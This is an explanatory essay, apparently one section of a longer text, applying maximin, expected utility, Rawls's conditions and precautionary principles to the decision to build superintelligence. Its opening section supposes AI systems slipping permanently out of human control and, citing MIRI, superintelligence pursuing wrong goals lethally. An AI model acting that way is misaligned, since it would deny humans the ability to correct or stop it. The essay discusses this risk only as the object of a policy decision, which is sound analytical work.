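# Maximin and precautionary decision rules applied to catastrophic AI risk

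## The choice about advanced AI and the rules for making it

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. It could bring very large benefits, and it could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that catastrophe is, with some dismissing it and others expecting it. A developer must therefore decide whether it may proceed, and a society must decide whether to let it, without an agreed probability of catastrophe.

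Two well-known rules from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, apply to the choice about advanced AI. Someone following maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Someone following expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The two rules can lead to opposite choices about superintelligence.

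### What people fear, and what they propose

For this choice, an AI catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Only the impossible cases are permanent, so only those count as catastrophes here. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), such scenarios would not always lead to extinction, but they would probably lock humanity indefinitely into a poor future, anything from dystopia to complete marginalisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people passively cede control, perhaps because AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental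 influence.

(The word "superintelligence" needs some care. Six American AI companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out, the term there refers broadly to AI of any kind.)

Some leading AI scientists share this fear. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes them as the three most cited living scientists in the field. MIRI goes much further and expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Its researchers think that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that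 these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

Other experts find all this implausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. Experiments have not settled the disagreement. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored the existing studies for validity and gave a rating of weak plausibility. It warns that the rating reflects how immature the science of evaluation is and does not mean that the risk is low.

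AI company leaders and forecasters disagree about whether to limit, slow or pause AI development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman hold that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He would slow development but not stop it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing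 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares developing advanced AI to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. He advises stopping the car. He at first likened Amodei's advice to slowing to about 50 km/h, but after Amodei put figures on his proposals, Häggström decided that 85 was more accurate.

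That image relies heavily on maximin reasoning, because the driver has no idea of the odds, going over the edge is fatal, and stopping would sacrifice almost nothing. Amodei would presumably dispute the last point, since he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. A driver rushing someone to hospital would have more to lose by stopping, and might weigh the danger of the fog differently.

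### The choice as a table

Decision theorists set out problems like this in a table. Each row is an option, and each column is a state of the world, a way things might be that the chooser is unsure about and cannot affect. Each cell holds the outcome of taking that option in that state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a walker chooses whether to take an umbrella. Without it, the stroll is very comfortable if the weather stays dry and miserable if it rains. With it, the stroll is comfortable in either case.

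The choice about superintelligence has the same structure as the umbrella choice. People can proceed by developing superintelligence now, or hold back until some condition is met. Holding back corresponds to taking the umbrella, and the unknown weather corresponds to whether people could control a superintelligence if they built it now.

| Option | Superintelligence is controllable | Superintelligence is uncontrollable |
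|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 (a good future with superintelligence) | 0 (extinction) |
| Hold back | 60 (today's world continues) | 60 (today's world continues) |

The numbers in the table are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is. Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, so 0, 1 and 2 would do as well as 0, 60 and 100. The utilities here are cardinal, which means that the distances between them also matter. The step from extinction to today's world (60) is 1.5 times as large as the step from today's world to the good future (40). The end points of 0 and 100 are arbitrary, like the numbers given to the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer, so the only substantive assumption is where today's world falls between them.

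The usual method for putting a number on how good an outcome is relies on lotteries, and goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller compares a guaranteed trip to Bangkok with a lottery whose prize is a trip to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chances are adjusted until the two options seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

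Putting today's world at 60, as the table does, means being indifferent between keeping it for certain and accepting a gamble with a 60% chance of the good future and a 40% chance of extinction. Many people would find that risk far too high. Someone who would accept at most a 1% chance of extinction has to put today's world at 99. Someone who thinks the good future is better than the present, but would refuse the gamble at any chance of extinction, cannot put today's world anywhere on the scale. The method depends on the assumption, which decision theorists call continuity, that a small enough chance of even the worst outcome is worth taking.

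### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

So far the table contains no probabilities. Whether the chooser may add them depends on what the chooser knows, and the economist Frank Knight drew the standard distinction in 1921. Under risk, in Knight's sense, the chooser knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a roulette player does. Under Knightian uncertainty, the chooser knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that this condition is real, contrary to a standard view in economics, and that it may well affect the regulation of AI. He also observes that it makes maximin tempting.

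Many real cases lie between the two. Under bounded uncertainty, for example, a chooser may know only that a probability is between 1% and 20%. Ignorance is a more serious problem than any of these, because the chooser cannot even list the outcomes. A table cannot represent ignorance, since nobody can add a column for a possibility no one has thought of. A table with two columns for superintelligence therefore assumes that people understand the main possibilities, even if they don't know how likely each one is.

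Not everyone uses the words this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who consults her own beliefs about the weather before a summit attempt as choosing under uncertainty, even if those beliefs amount to probabilities. The difference is substantive. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, they determine a unique set of probabilities that the person acts on. Someone who thinks rationality requires meeting Savage's conditions will doubt that a rational chooser is ever in Knightian uncertainty, and will look for the probability of AI catastrophe in the chooser's own judgement.

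### Two rules, two answers

Maximin does not use probabilities. It entered decision theory through statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald applied theorems about two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss to the statistician's choices. The statistician in effect plays against nature and prepares for nature's worst move. In the table, the worst outcome of proceeding is 0 and the worst outcome of holding back is 60, so a follower of maximin holds back and is sure to get at least 60, whatever the truth about superintelligence.

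Expected utility, by contrast, is a weighted average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it as the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each with a weight equal to its probability. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence is uncontrollable, then:

- Expected utility of proceeding = (1 − *p*) × 100 + *p* × 0
- Expected utility of holding back = (1 − *p*) × 60 + *p* × 60 = 60

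With a 10% chance of catastrophe, proceeding has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, compared with 60 for holding back, so someone who maximizes expected utility would proceed.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the dispute about AI is partly about what they should be. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 10% but today's world is worth 95, holding back wins by 95 to 90. If today's world stays at 60 but the chance of catastrophe rises to 50%, the value of proceeding falls to 50 and holding back wins again. Serious estimates of the chance differ by at least this much. MIRI quotes two from Hinton alone. He called a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years reasonable, and in April 2024 he gave a figure of more than 50%. Neither is quite the *p* in the table, which is the chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence now. But if we use them for lack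 of better estimates, with today's world at 60, the first favours proceeding and the second favours holding back.

None of this matters to a follower of maximin, who needs only the ranking of the outcomes. The answer is the same whether today's world is worth 99 or 1, and whether the chance of catastrophe is 50% or one in a billion. This is attractive if nobody can defend a figure for *p*, because the decision does not depend on one. It also makes the rule look extreme. Even if today's world were worth 1, barely better than extinction, a follower of maximin would give up a near-certain 100 to keep it.

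The table's structure is open to dispute, as well as its numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. If he is right, the table would need separate rows for careful and careless development instead of a single row for proceeding. Controllability would also no longer be a state of the world that the chooser cannot affect, as the weather is for the walker.

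The row for holding back shows today's world continuing in both columns, which is a fair description if everyone holds back. But a single company that stops while its rivals carry on may still face extinction if superintelligence is uncontrollable. Its worst outcome is then 0 whichever option it takes, so maximin gives it no reason to prefer one to the other. The developer's decision table may therefore differ from society's.

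Getting from a table like this to a decision takes several steps. One is to choose a rule. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable only under three conditions, and later writers have used these to build precautionary principles, rules that call for or permit action against a serious threat before anyone has established its likelihood. One also has to decide whether "proceed" means a single release or the whole course of development, and then test Rawls's conditions against what people know about AI. If the conditions seem to hold, the answer still needs checking against expected utility, because the economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. If the verdict favours holding back, somebody still has to specify who must hold back, who will enforce this, and what would have to happen before they may proceed.

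## Rawls's three conditions for reasoning by maximin

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) used maximin to argue about the basic institutions of a society, not about technology or disasters. He wanted an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that institutions should produce as much well-being as possible. In section 26 he explains the rule and warns that it is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". He thought it suited only situations with certain unusual features, and he took his list of them from the economist William Fellner.

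### Rawls's table

Rawls illustrates the rule with a chooser who has three options and faces three possible circumstances. The chooser does not know which circumstance is the actual one and cannot affect it. A table lists the gain or loss from each option in each circumstance, in hundreds of dollars.

| Option | Circumstance c1 | Circumstance c2 | Circumstance c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
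| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

(Some copies of the revised edition have −5 where the table above has 5, but Rawls's comment on the table makes it clear that he meant a gain.)

The worst result is a loss of $700 under d1, a loss of $800 under d2, and a gain of $500 under d3. Someone following maximin therefore chooses d3. The name comes from *maximum minimorum*, the largest of the minimums.

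Rawls grants that the more natural method is to compare the options' average gains, weighted by probability. If the three circumstances are equally likely, this method also favours d3, which gains about $633 on average, against $433 for each of the others. But if the chances of c1, c2 and c3 are 10%, 40% and 50%, the average gains are $850 for d1, $900 for d2 and $690 for d3. The method then favours d2, even though d2 has the largest possible loss. Someone who still chooses d3 needs a reason to give up $210 on average for safety.

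The entries in Rawls's table are sums of money, and in the 1971 edition he stressed that they are not utilities. An $800 loss might annoy one person and leave another homeless. The table is the same for both, so it can't show whether either should follow maximin.

### The conditions

Rawls's first condition is that, since maximin ignores probabilities, there must be "some reason for sharply discounting estimates of these probabilities". He has in mind a situation in which nobody can know the probabilities, or in which any such knowledge is extremely insecure. He thinks people in that situation should distrust probability calculations unless they have no other way to decide, particularly if the decision is a fundamental one that they will have to justify to others.

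The second condition is that the chooser cares "very little, if anything" for gains above the guaranteed minimum, which is the worst outcome of the option that maximin selects. In the table, this minimum is $500, so the condition holds for someone who would hardly care about a few hundred dollars more.

The third condition is that the rejected options have outcomes "that one can hardly accept". For this condition to hold, losing $700 or $800 would have to be ruinous.

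Imagine a tenant with no savings who owes $500 in rent tomorrow and has no idea which circumstance she is in. Choosing d3 guarantees that she can pay the rent. More money would be pleasant but would change little, and a debt would mean eviction. All three conditions hold, and d3 looks like the right choice. Changing any one of these details makes that less obvious. She would be very tempted by d2 if she learned from a reliable source that c1 had a one-in-a-million chance, if an extra $900 would pay for an operation she badly needs, or if a rich aunt would cover any loss.

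Rawls says that the conditions work best together, and that the model case for maximin is one in which all three hold to the highest degree. In 1971 he called the rule a maxim, or rule of thumb, and denied that it was self-evident. Section 26 contains no method for cases in which one condition holds strongly and another weakly. Most real decisions are like that, and he did not address such cases until much later.

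### A case that maximin gets wrong

Rawls also supplies a counterexample. Let *n* be any whole number, and suppose a chooser faces these two options:

| Option | Bad circumstance | Good circumstance |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0 | *n* |
| Play safe | 1/*n* | 1 |

Playing safe yields 1/*n* or 1, and gambling yields 0 or *n*. A follower of maximin always plays safe, because 1/*n* is always more than 0. This may be reasonable if *n* is 2, but if *n* is a million, the chooser gives up a chance of a million to be sure of at least a millionth. Rawls accepts that as *n* increases, it eventually becomes irrational not to gamble.

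If the entries are utilities and the chooser has a probability for the bad circumstance, we can work out where expected utility starts to favour the gamble. Call that probability *q*. Gambling has the higher expected utility when:

(1 − *q*) × *n* > *q* × 1/*n* + (1 − *q*) × 1

which simplifies to *n*(*n* − 1) > *q*/(1 − *q*). If the bad circumstance has a 50% chance, gambling wins from *n* = 2 onwards. Even if the bad circumstance has a 99% chance, gambling wins from *n* = 11. However likely the bad circumstance is, short of certainty, some value of *n* is large enough to make the gamble better.

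The three conditions explain why maximin fails here. As *n* grows, the possible gain above the guaranteed minimum becomes enormous, so a chooser can hardly be indifferent to it, and the outcome that maximin avoids is barely worse than that minimum. The payoffs in the earlier table for superintelligence follow much the same pattern if today's world is worth only 1, and Rawls's conditions then give no reason to follow maximin.

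Rawls raised the example because critics might make a similar complaint about his views on economic inequality. He replied that such extreme cases do not arise in a real society, where his other principles and a competitive economy leave far fewer possibilities open. This may be a good reply for a theory of justice, but it relies on facts about economies, so anyone who applies maximin to something else has to check whether the real options resemble the ones with a large *n*.

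### The original position

Rawls was interested in a choice made in what he called the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it as a thought experiment in which free and equal people agree on principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences, and that they share certain fundamental interests, but they do not know their own talents, social position or aims in life, or their society's history. Rawls thought that whatever they agreed to would be fair, because nobody could tailor the principles to their own advantage.

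The people in the original position choose from a list of theories, and Rawls argued that they would settle on two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society as much as possible. The limit on inequalities is called the difference principle. The main rival on the list is the principle of average utility, which directs a society to maximize its members' average well-being.

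According to Rawls, the two principles are those a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign that person's place. This resembles Wald's game against nature. But Rawls does not allow the people in the original position to reason from false premises, so they do not believe they have an enemy, and their caution has to come from the three conditions.

Rawls thought that the original position meets all three conditions to a high degree. Behind the veil, people have no basis for estimating their chances of ending up rich or poor, or in a majority or a minority. They cannot even list the forms their society might take. This puts them closer to ignorance than to Knightian uncertainty, so Rawls claimed only that his argument was related to maximin. The two principles also secure a satisfactory minimum, and people who put their basic liberties first would not risk them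 for a chance to become richer. The principle of average utility, by contrast, might permit serious violations of liberty, or even slavery, if others gained enough from them. Rawls left open whether this would ever happen, because his argument required only that people in the original position could not rule it out.

Without the first condition, people behind the veil can choose a different principle. Rawls shows that if they assume they have an equal chance of being anyone, their expected well-being in a society equals its average well-being, and they will choose the principle of average utility. The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, held that expected utility was the right rule for the original position.

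Rawls used the veil of ignorance to keep out information that would bias the choice, so the people behind it lack probabilities by stipulation. But if a government deciding about superintelligence lacks a probability of AI catastrophe, that is because the evidence is missing or hard to interpret, and the government may be able to get more. Whether the first condition holds for AI is therefore a factual question that nobody can settle by stipulation.

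### Maximin and the difference principle

People often confuse maximin with the difference principle, partly because economists have used the word "maximin" for both. The difference principle is about how to share things among people, and it applies even if nothing is uncertain. Suppose one economic system would give the poorest group $20,000 a year and the richest $100,000, and another would give them $30,000 and $50,000. Everyone knows these figures and who will be in which group. The difference principle favours the second system because the poorest do better under it. Maximin, in the sense used here, is a rule for choosing under uncertainty, so it does not apply when every option has only one possible outcome.

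Maximin and the difference principle lead to the same choice if someone must choose a system without knowing which group they will belong to. A follower of maximin compares the worst position in each system and also picks the second system. It is therefore natural to read *A Theory of Justice* as deriving the difference principle from maximin.

Rawls spent years correcting that reading. When economists were discussing maximin as a criterion of fairness for income tax, Rawls (1974) told them in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that this criterion and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the criterion did not depend on the rule. In a reply to two critics, Alexander and Musgrave, Rawls (1974) divided his argument into two comparisons. The first compares his two principles with average utility. The second compares them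 with a mixed theory that keeps the equal liberties and fair opportunities but replaces the difference principle with average utility.

Rawls developed this division in a 2001 restatement of his theory. Only the first comparison uses maximin. He described the resemblance between the rule and the difference principle as misleading, and called his failure to explain this in 1971 a serious fault. A person can therefore reject the difference principle, perhaps because it forbids large gains for most people if the poorest lose a little, and still think maximin is the right rule for a choice about AI that might end in extinction. Accepting the difference principle does not commit anyone to maximin either.

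### How much depends on the first condition

Rawls's 2001 restatement also gives his clearest account of how the conditions fit together. He agreed with Harsanyi that maximin would be irrational as a general decision rule and denied that he had ever proposed it as one. He then restated the conditions, including the first, that the choosers have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities, and the third, that the worst outcomes of the other options are significantly below the guaranteed minimum. The third condition holds fully if those outcomes are altogether intolerable.

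In *A Theory of Justice*, the second condition is that the chooser cares very little for gains above the minimum. Rawls's 2001 restatement shifts the emphasis to the minimum itself, and the condition holds if that minimum is quite satisfactory. Rawls treated this as the reason for not caring much about further gains, but a person with a comfortable salary may find it quite satisfactory and still care a great deal about a chance to double it.

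Rawls then addressed the question he had left open in 1971, saying that the three conditions need not all hold fully. If the third holds fully and the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory, the first need only hold in part. He said the first condition has a relatively minor role in his comparison with average utility, and he wanted to avoid relying on it because it raises difficult questions in the theory of probability.

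Rawls built one argument mainly on the third condition. The people in the original position act as trustees for the citizens they represent, and no responsible trustee would gamble with someone's basic rights if a satisfactory alternative was available. For example, they would not accept weaker protection for minority religions in the hope that the person they represent belongs to the majority. Rawls thought anyone who made that bet would not understand what religious convictions mean to the people who hold them. The trustees' agreement is also permanent. Someone who chooses alone can take a chance and try to recover if it goes badly, but anyone who makes an agreement in good faith has to be able to live with its worst result.

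Rawls based a separate argument on the second condition. He held that the guaranteed minimum is highly satisfactory because his two principles put basic rights beyond political bargaining, give citizens a fairly clear basis for settling disputes, and encourage them to compromise with each other. Average utility would make rights depend on complicated and speculative calculations, which people who stood to lose would suspect of being self-serving. Rawls suggested that the minimum might even be close to the best that any society could achieve in practice. If so, his citizens give up little by choosing to guarantee it.

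These arguments still assume that the trustees lack well-founded probabilities. Rawls required a well-founded probability to rest on some established facts or well-supported beliefs about the world, and the trustees' general knowledge may not be enough. They know that their society has the resources for a constitutional democracy, but they don't know whether its people have the political will. Rawls's example is Germany between 1870 and 1945, which had the wealth and the educated citizens but not the will. He acknowledged that his requirement conflicts with the view that any personal degree of belief counts as a probability. Followers of Savage hold that view, so they will say that the first condition never holds.

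The table for superintelligence shows what remains of the first condition. If today's world is worth *u*, proceeding and holding back have equal expected utility when the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *u*/100. This break-even probability is 40% when *u* is 60 and 1% when *u* is 99. If the chance of gains matters little to the chooser and the possible loss is immense, today's world belongs near the top of the scale, so even a small probability of catastrophe favours holding back.

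Suppose the chooser knows only that the probability is between 2% and 20%. If today's world is worth 99, holding back has the higher expected utility across the whole range, so the chooser does not need a precise figure and both rules give the same answer. If today's world is worth 60, proceeding has the higher expected utility across the whole range, and a follower of maximin would have to explain why disregarding the estimates is justified. The choice is harder when the range includes the break-even probability, as it would if the estimates ran from 0.01% to 20% and today's world was worth 99. The chooser would then have to settle on a figure before using expected utility to decide, but could use maximin without one.

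Rawls discussed a translation of this kind. A utilitarian might explain the trustees' caution with a curve of well-being that falls steeply below the guaranteed minimum and is almost flat above it. Rawls did not object to the curve, but he denied that it made his theory utilitarian, because he would base it on an ideal of free and equal citizens, not on people's actual preferences. He also thought that some interests are not negotiable. A person who feels that way about human survival rejects the assumption of continuity, so there may be no break-even probability for them.

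On Rawls's mature view, then, maximin can still apply when rough probabilities are available, but not when reliable ones are, because the first condition must hold at least in part. If good evidence put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, nothing in his text would justify ignoring that estimate. Rawls was writing about principles of justice, so applying the relaxed conditions to a decision about technology extends his argument and needs its own defence. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later made such an extension when he based a precautionary principle on the three conditions.

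### What the conditions ask about AI

Whether the first condition holds for AI depends on whether anyone has an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe that rests on established facts or well-supported beliefs, and that is reliable enough to show whether the probability is above or below the break-even point. Disagreement among experts is relevant here, as is the quality of the reasons behind each estimate.

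The second condition requires judging whether people could expect a satisfactory future at worst if they did not build superintelligence now, and how much they would care about the benefits they gave up or postponed. Rawls's citizens give up extra wealth to protect their liberties, but a person with an incurable disease might be giving up something much more important if superintelligence were delayed.

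The third condition applies to both options, so we have to ask whether proceeding could lead to outcomes that people can hardly accept and whether holding back could lead to any that are just as bad. Anyone who relies on the table for superintelligence has to show that holding back would keep today's world going.

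## Choosing a formulation of the precautionary principle

Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions, joining an argument that environmental lawyers had been having for about two decades. International agreements have included such principles since the 1980s, but their wording varies, and so does their effect. The usual summary is "better safe than sorry", but two people who accept it can still disagree about superintelligence, because one may think it permits governments to act against an unproven danger and the other that it requires them to.

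### The official texts

Most discussions begin with Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars states from citing a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective protection when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage. Because the rule covers only cost-effective measures, a government that does nothing because every available measure costs too much has not broken it.

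The Wingspread Statement, which came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, is more demanding. Under the text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The threat need not be serious or irreversible. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof, and the decision process must be open and democratic, include those who may be affected, and examine every alternative, including no action.

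In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) observes that the Wingspread statement goes further than the Rio Declaration. He also quotes a stricter wording from the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed unless people fully understand their potential adverse effects. Nobody fully understands the potential effects of superintelligence, so this wording would rule out developing it, but it would probably have ruled out building the railways too.

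The European Commission took a more administrative approach in its communication of February 2000. Regulators may invoke the principle if a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but the evidence is too incomplete or inconclusive to determine the risk. Their measures should be proportionate, consistent with how they treat similar cases, and open to review when new evidence arrives. Regulators should also examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. *Implementing the Precautionary Principle* (Geistfeld 2001) reports that the European Union considers the principle "full-fledged and general" international law.

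Suppose a government is considering a law to stop companies from developing superintelligence for now, and the companies object that nobody has proved the danger. Under the Rio wording, that objection fails, but the government still has to show that the law is cost-effective, which reopens the argument about how much people would lose by holding back. Under Wingspread, some precaution is due, and it is for the companies to show that their work is safe. An official who follows the Commission's guidance would ask for a scientific evaluation first, and might then decide that compulsory testing was proportionate and a ban was not. (All three texts concern health and the environment. Extinction is plainly a matter of health, but applying them to a permanent loss of control that leaves everyone alive would stretch the wording.)

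### Damage, knowledge and remedy

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson looked for a common structure behind such texts. His version can be written as a sentence with three blanks: if an activity might cause damage of kind *D*, and the evidence linking the activity to that damage meets standard *K*, then decision-makers should apply remedy *R*. Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes these parts as a condition about harm, a condition about knowledge and a proposed remedy.

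Each way of filling the blanks makes a different principle. For AI, *D* might be any harm to health, including harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice, or only AI catastrophe. The evidence might have to show that the damage is likely, that it has a plausible mechanism, or merely that nobody can rule it out. The remedy could be a ban, a period of compulsory testing or more research. These options alone yield 18 principles. Critics of "the" precautionary principle usually have in mind a version that combines a very low standard of evidence with a very drastic remedy, while its defenders are usually thinking of a different version.

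People often sort formulations of the precautionary principle into weak and strong versions. On a weak version, uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of a serious threat. On a strong version, a serious and scientifically plausible threat makes precaution compulsory. The Rio Declaration is the standard example of a weak version, and the Wingspread Statement is a stronger one.

Steel describes a dilemma that critics pose about weak and strong versions of the principle. They say weak versions are trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and strong versions are self-defeating because precautions carry dangers of their own. Sunstein argued in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the principle therefore forbids every course of action, including inaction.

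The complaint that weak versions are trivial is a little unfair, because regulators have waited for proof before acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, whose connection with lung disease was often established too late to prevent severe damage. But a weak version does not determine whether to proceed or hold back. A government could accept the Rio formulation in full, find that a pause would cost too much, and let AI companies continue.

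### Deciding, procedure and evidence

Even a precisely worded precautionary principle can be any of three types of rule. A decision rule selects an option. A procedural rule governs how people make the decision, for example by requiring them to consult those at risk. An evidence rule (philosophers say "epistemic") governs what decision-makers should believe, or how much evidence they should require before acting on a belief.

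Maximin is a decision rule, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed it in 1997 as a formal version of the precautionary principle. Others prefer minimax regret. To use that rule, the chooser works out for each state of the world how far each option falls short of the best available option, and then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Hansson showed that these rules can conflict. In his example, a lake may be dying, and people can add iron acetate to it or do nothing. The iron might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail, and in every case it does some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the outcomes are:

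| Option | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Someone who follows maximin does nothing, to avoid the outcome valued at −17. Someone who follows minimax regret adds the iron, because the largest shortfall from adding it is 5, compared with 7 from doing nothing. Hansson thought that doing nothing was the precautionary choice, because precaution means avoiding the worst case, but many people who watched a lake die while officials did nothing would not call that precautionary.

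Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree about superintelligence. If catastrophe is worth 0, success 100 and today's world 60, proceeding could turn out at most 60 worse than holding back, and holding back at most 40 worse than proceeding, so both rules favour holding back. If today's world is worth 40 instead, the largest shortfall is 40 for proceeding and 60 for holding back, so minimax regret favours proceeding while maximin still favours holding back.

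In theory, procedural rules leave the outcome open. A rule that puts the burden of proof on developers allows them to build superintelligence if they demonstrate that it is safe. If nobody knows how to demonstrate that, however, the rule works as a ban until somebody finds out. The rule's strictness therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as proof.

Some formulations of the precautionary principle are rules for weighing evidence, applied before anyone chooses what to do. One proposal is to give more weight to evidence of serious harm than to evidence of safety. This idea has roots in the philosopher Hans Jonas's advice to listen to pessimistic forecasts before optimistic ones. Critics reply that systematically discounting evidence of safety will distort people's beliefs, which may itself do harm. Some defenders therefore exempt scientists, whose aim is to find the truth, and apply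 the rule only to regulators trying to avoid harm.

The effect of an evidence rule depends on the decision rule it is paired with. Suppose a regulator maximizes expected value, with catastrophe worth 0, proceeding safely worth 100 and today's world worth 85. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then 15%, so raising an estimate from 10% to 20% out of caution changes the decision from proceeding to holding back. If today's world is worth 60, the break-even probability is 40% and the same adjustment makes no difference. Under maximin, evidence about likelihood matters only for deciding which threats to take seriously at all.

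### Gardiner's Rawlsian core

Gardiner's principle is a decision rule that applies only under narrow conditions. His 2006 article on a core precautionary principle begins with a choice between two options. Option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone following maximin chooses B because its worst outcome is better than A's.

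Most people would agree, and Rawls's conditions explain why. The chooser does not know the odds, cares little about the extra $50, and finds getting shot unacceptable. If the chooser learned that A pays out in all but one case in ten million, and that B almost always ends with the slap, A would start to look better.

Under Gardiner's Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, people should take the precaution, meaning the option that maximin selects, when Rawls's three conditions hold: the likelihoods are unknown or very insecure, gains above the guaranteed minimum matter relatively little, and the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds a fourth condition, that the outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

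Maximin badly needs this addition because it ignores probabilities, so one absurd scenario can reverse its verdict. Suppose someone adds a column to the decision table in which a vengeful god tortures everyone for ever unless humanity builds superintelligence. The worst outcome of holding back is now eternal torture, which is worse than extinction, so a follower of maximin has to build it. The only way to prevent this is to keep such columns out of the table.

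Gardiner's formulation requires a standard for deciding which threats are credible. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends his own precautionary principle, suggests asking whether there are scientific arguments for a threat, based for example on precedent, analogy or how well the hypothesis fits with what people already know. He separates plausibility from probability, and allows that a threat may be plausible even if people think it will almost certainly not happen. This is somewhat awkward for Gardiner, because calling a threat realistic already implies something about its likelihood. But Gardiner only needs people to be able to identify credible threats without assigning them probabilities, as a doctor does when she dismisses a curse as the cause of a rash but takes a rare infection seriously without knowing how probable it is.

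Gardiner thought his principle matched ordinary judgements about buying insurance and also worked for climate change. The climate system is so complex that nobody can reliably predict the size, timing or distribution of the damage, which may be catastrophic. Stabilising emissions would be expensive but manageable for the world economy, especially compared with what climate change might cost. He thought people who disagree about climate policy mostly disagree about whether the principle's conditions hold, and can accept the principle itself.

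The claim about cost is the hardest to accept. A cost can be "manageable" without being "hardly worth caring about", and a family that can no longer afford heating would not call the loss small. The economist Jonathan Aldred offered a reading in 2013 that makes the condition easier to satisfy. On his reading, it holds if the bad outcomes are so bad that no possible gain could outweigh them. A person could badly want the cures that superintelligence might bring and still meet the condition by refusing to risk human survival for them. But like anyone who rejects continuity, that person has to refuse the gamble however small the danger becomes, as long as the threat counts as credible.

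Gardiner also thought a reasonable case could be made for applying the principle to genetically modified crops. That example now looks less convincing, and it illustrates how easily a new technology can seem to meet the conditions.

### Whether precaution has a core

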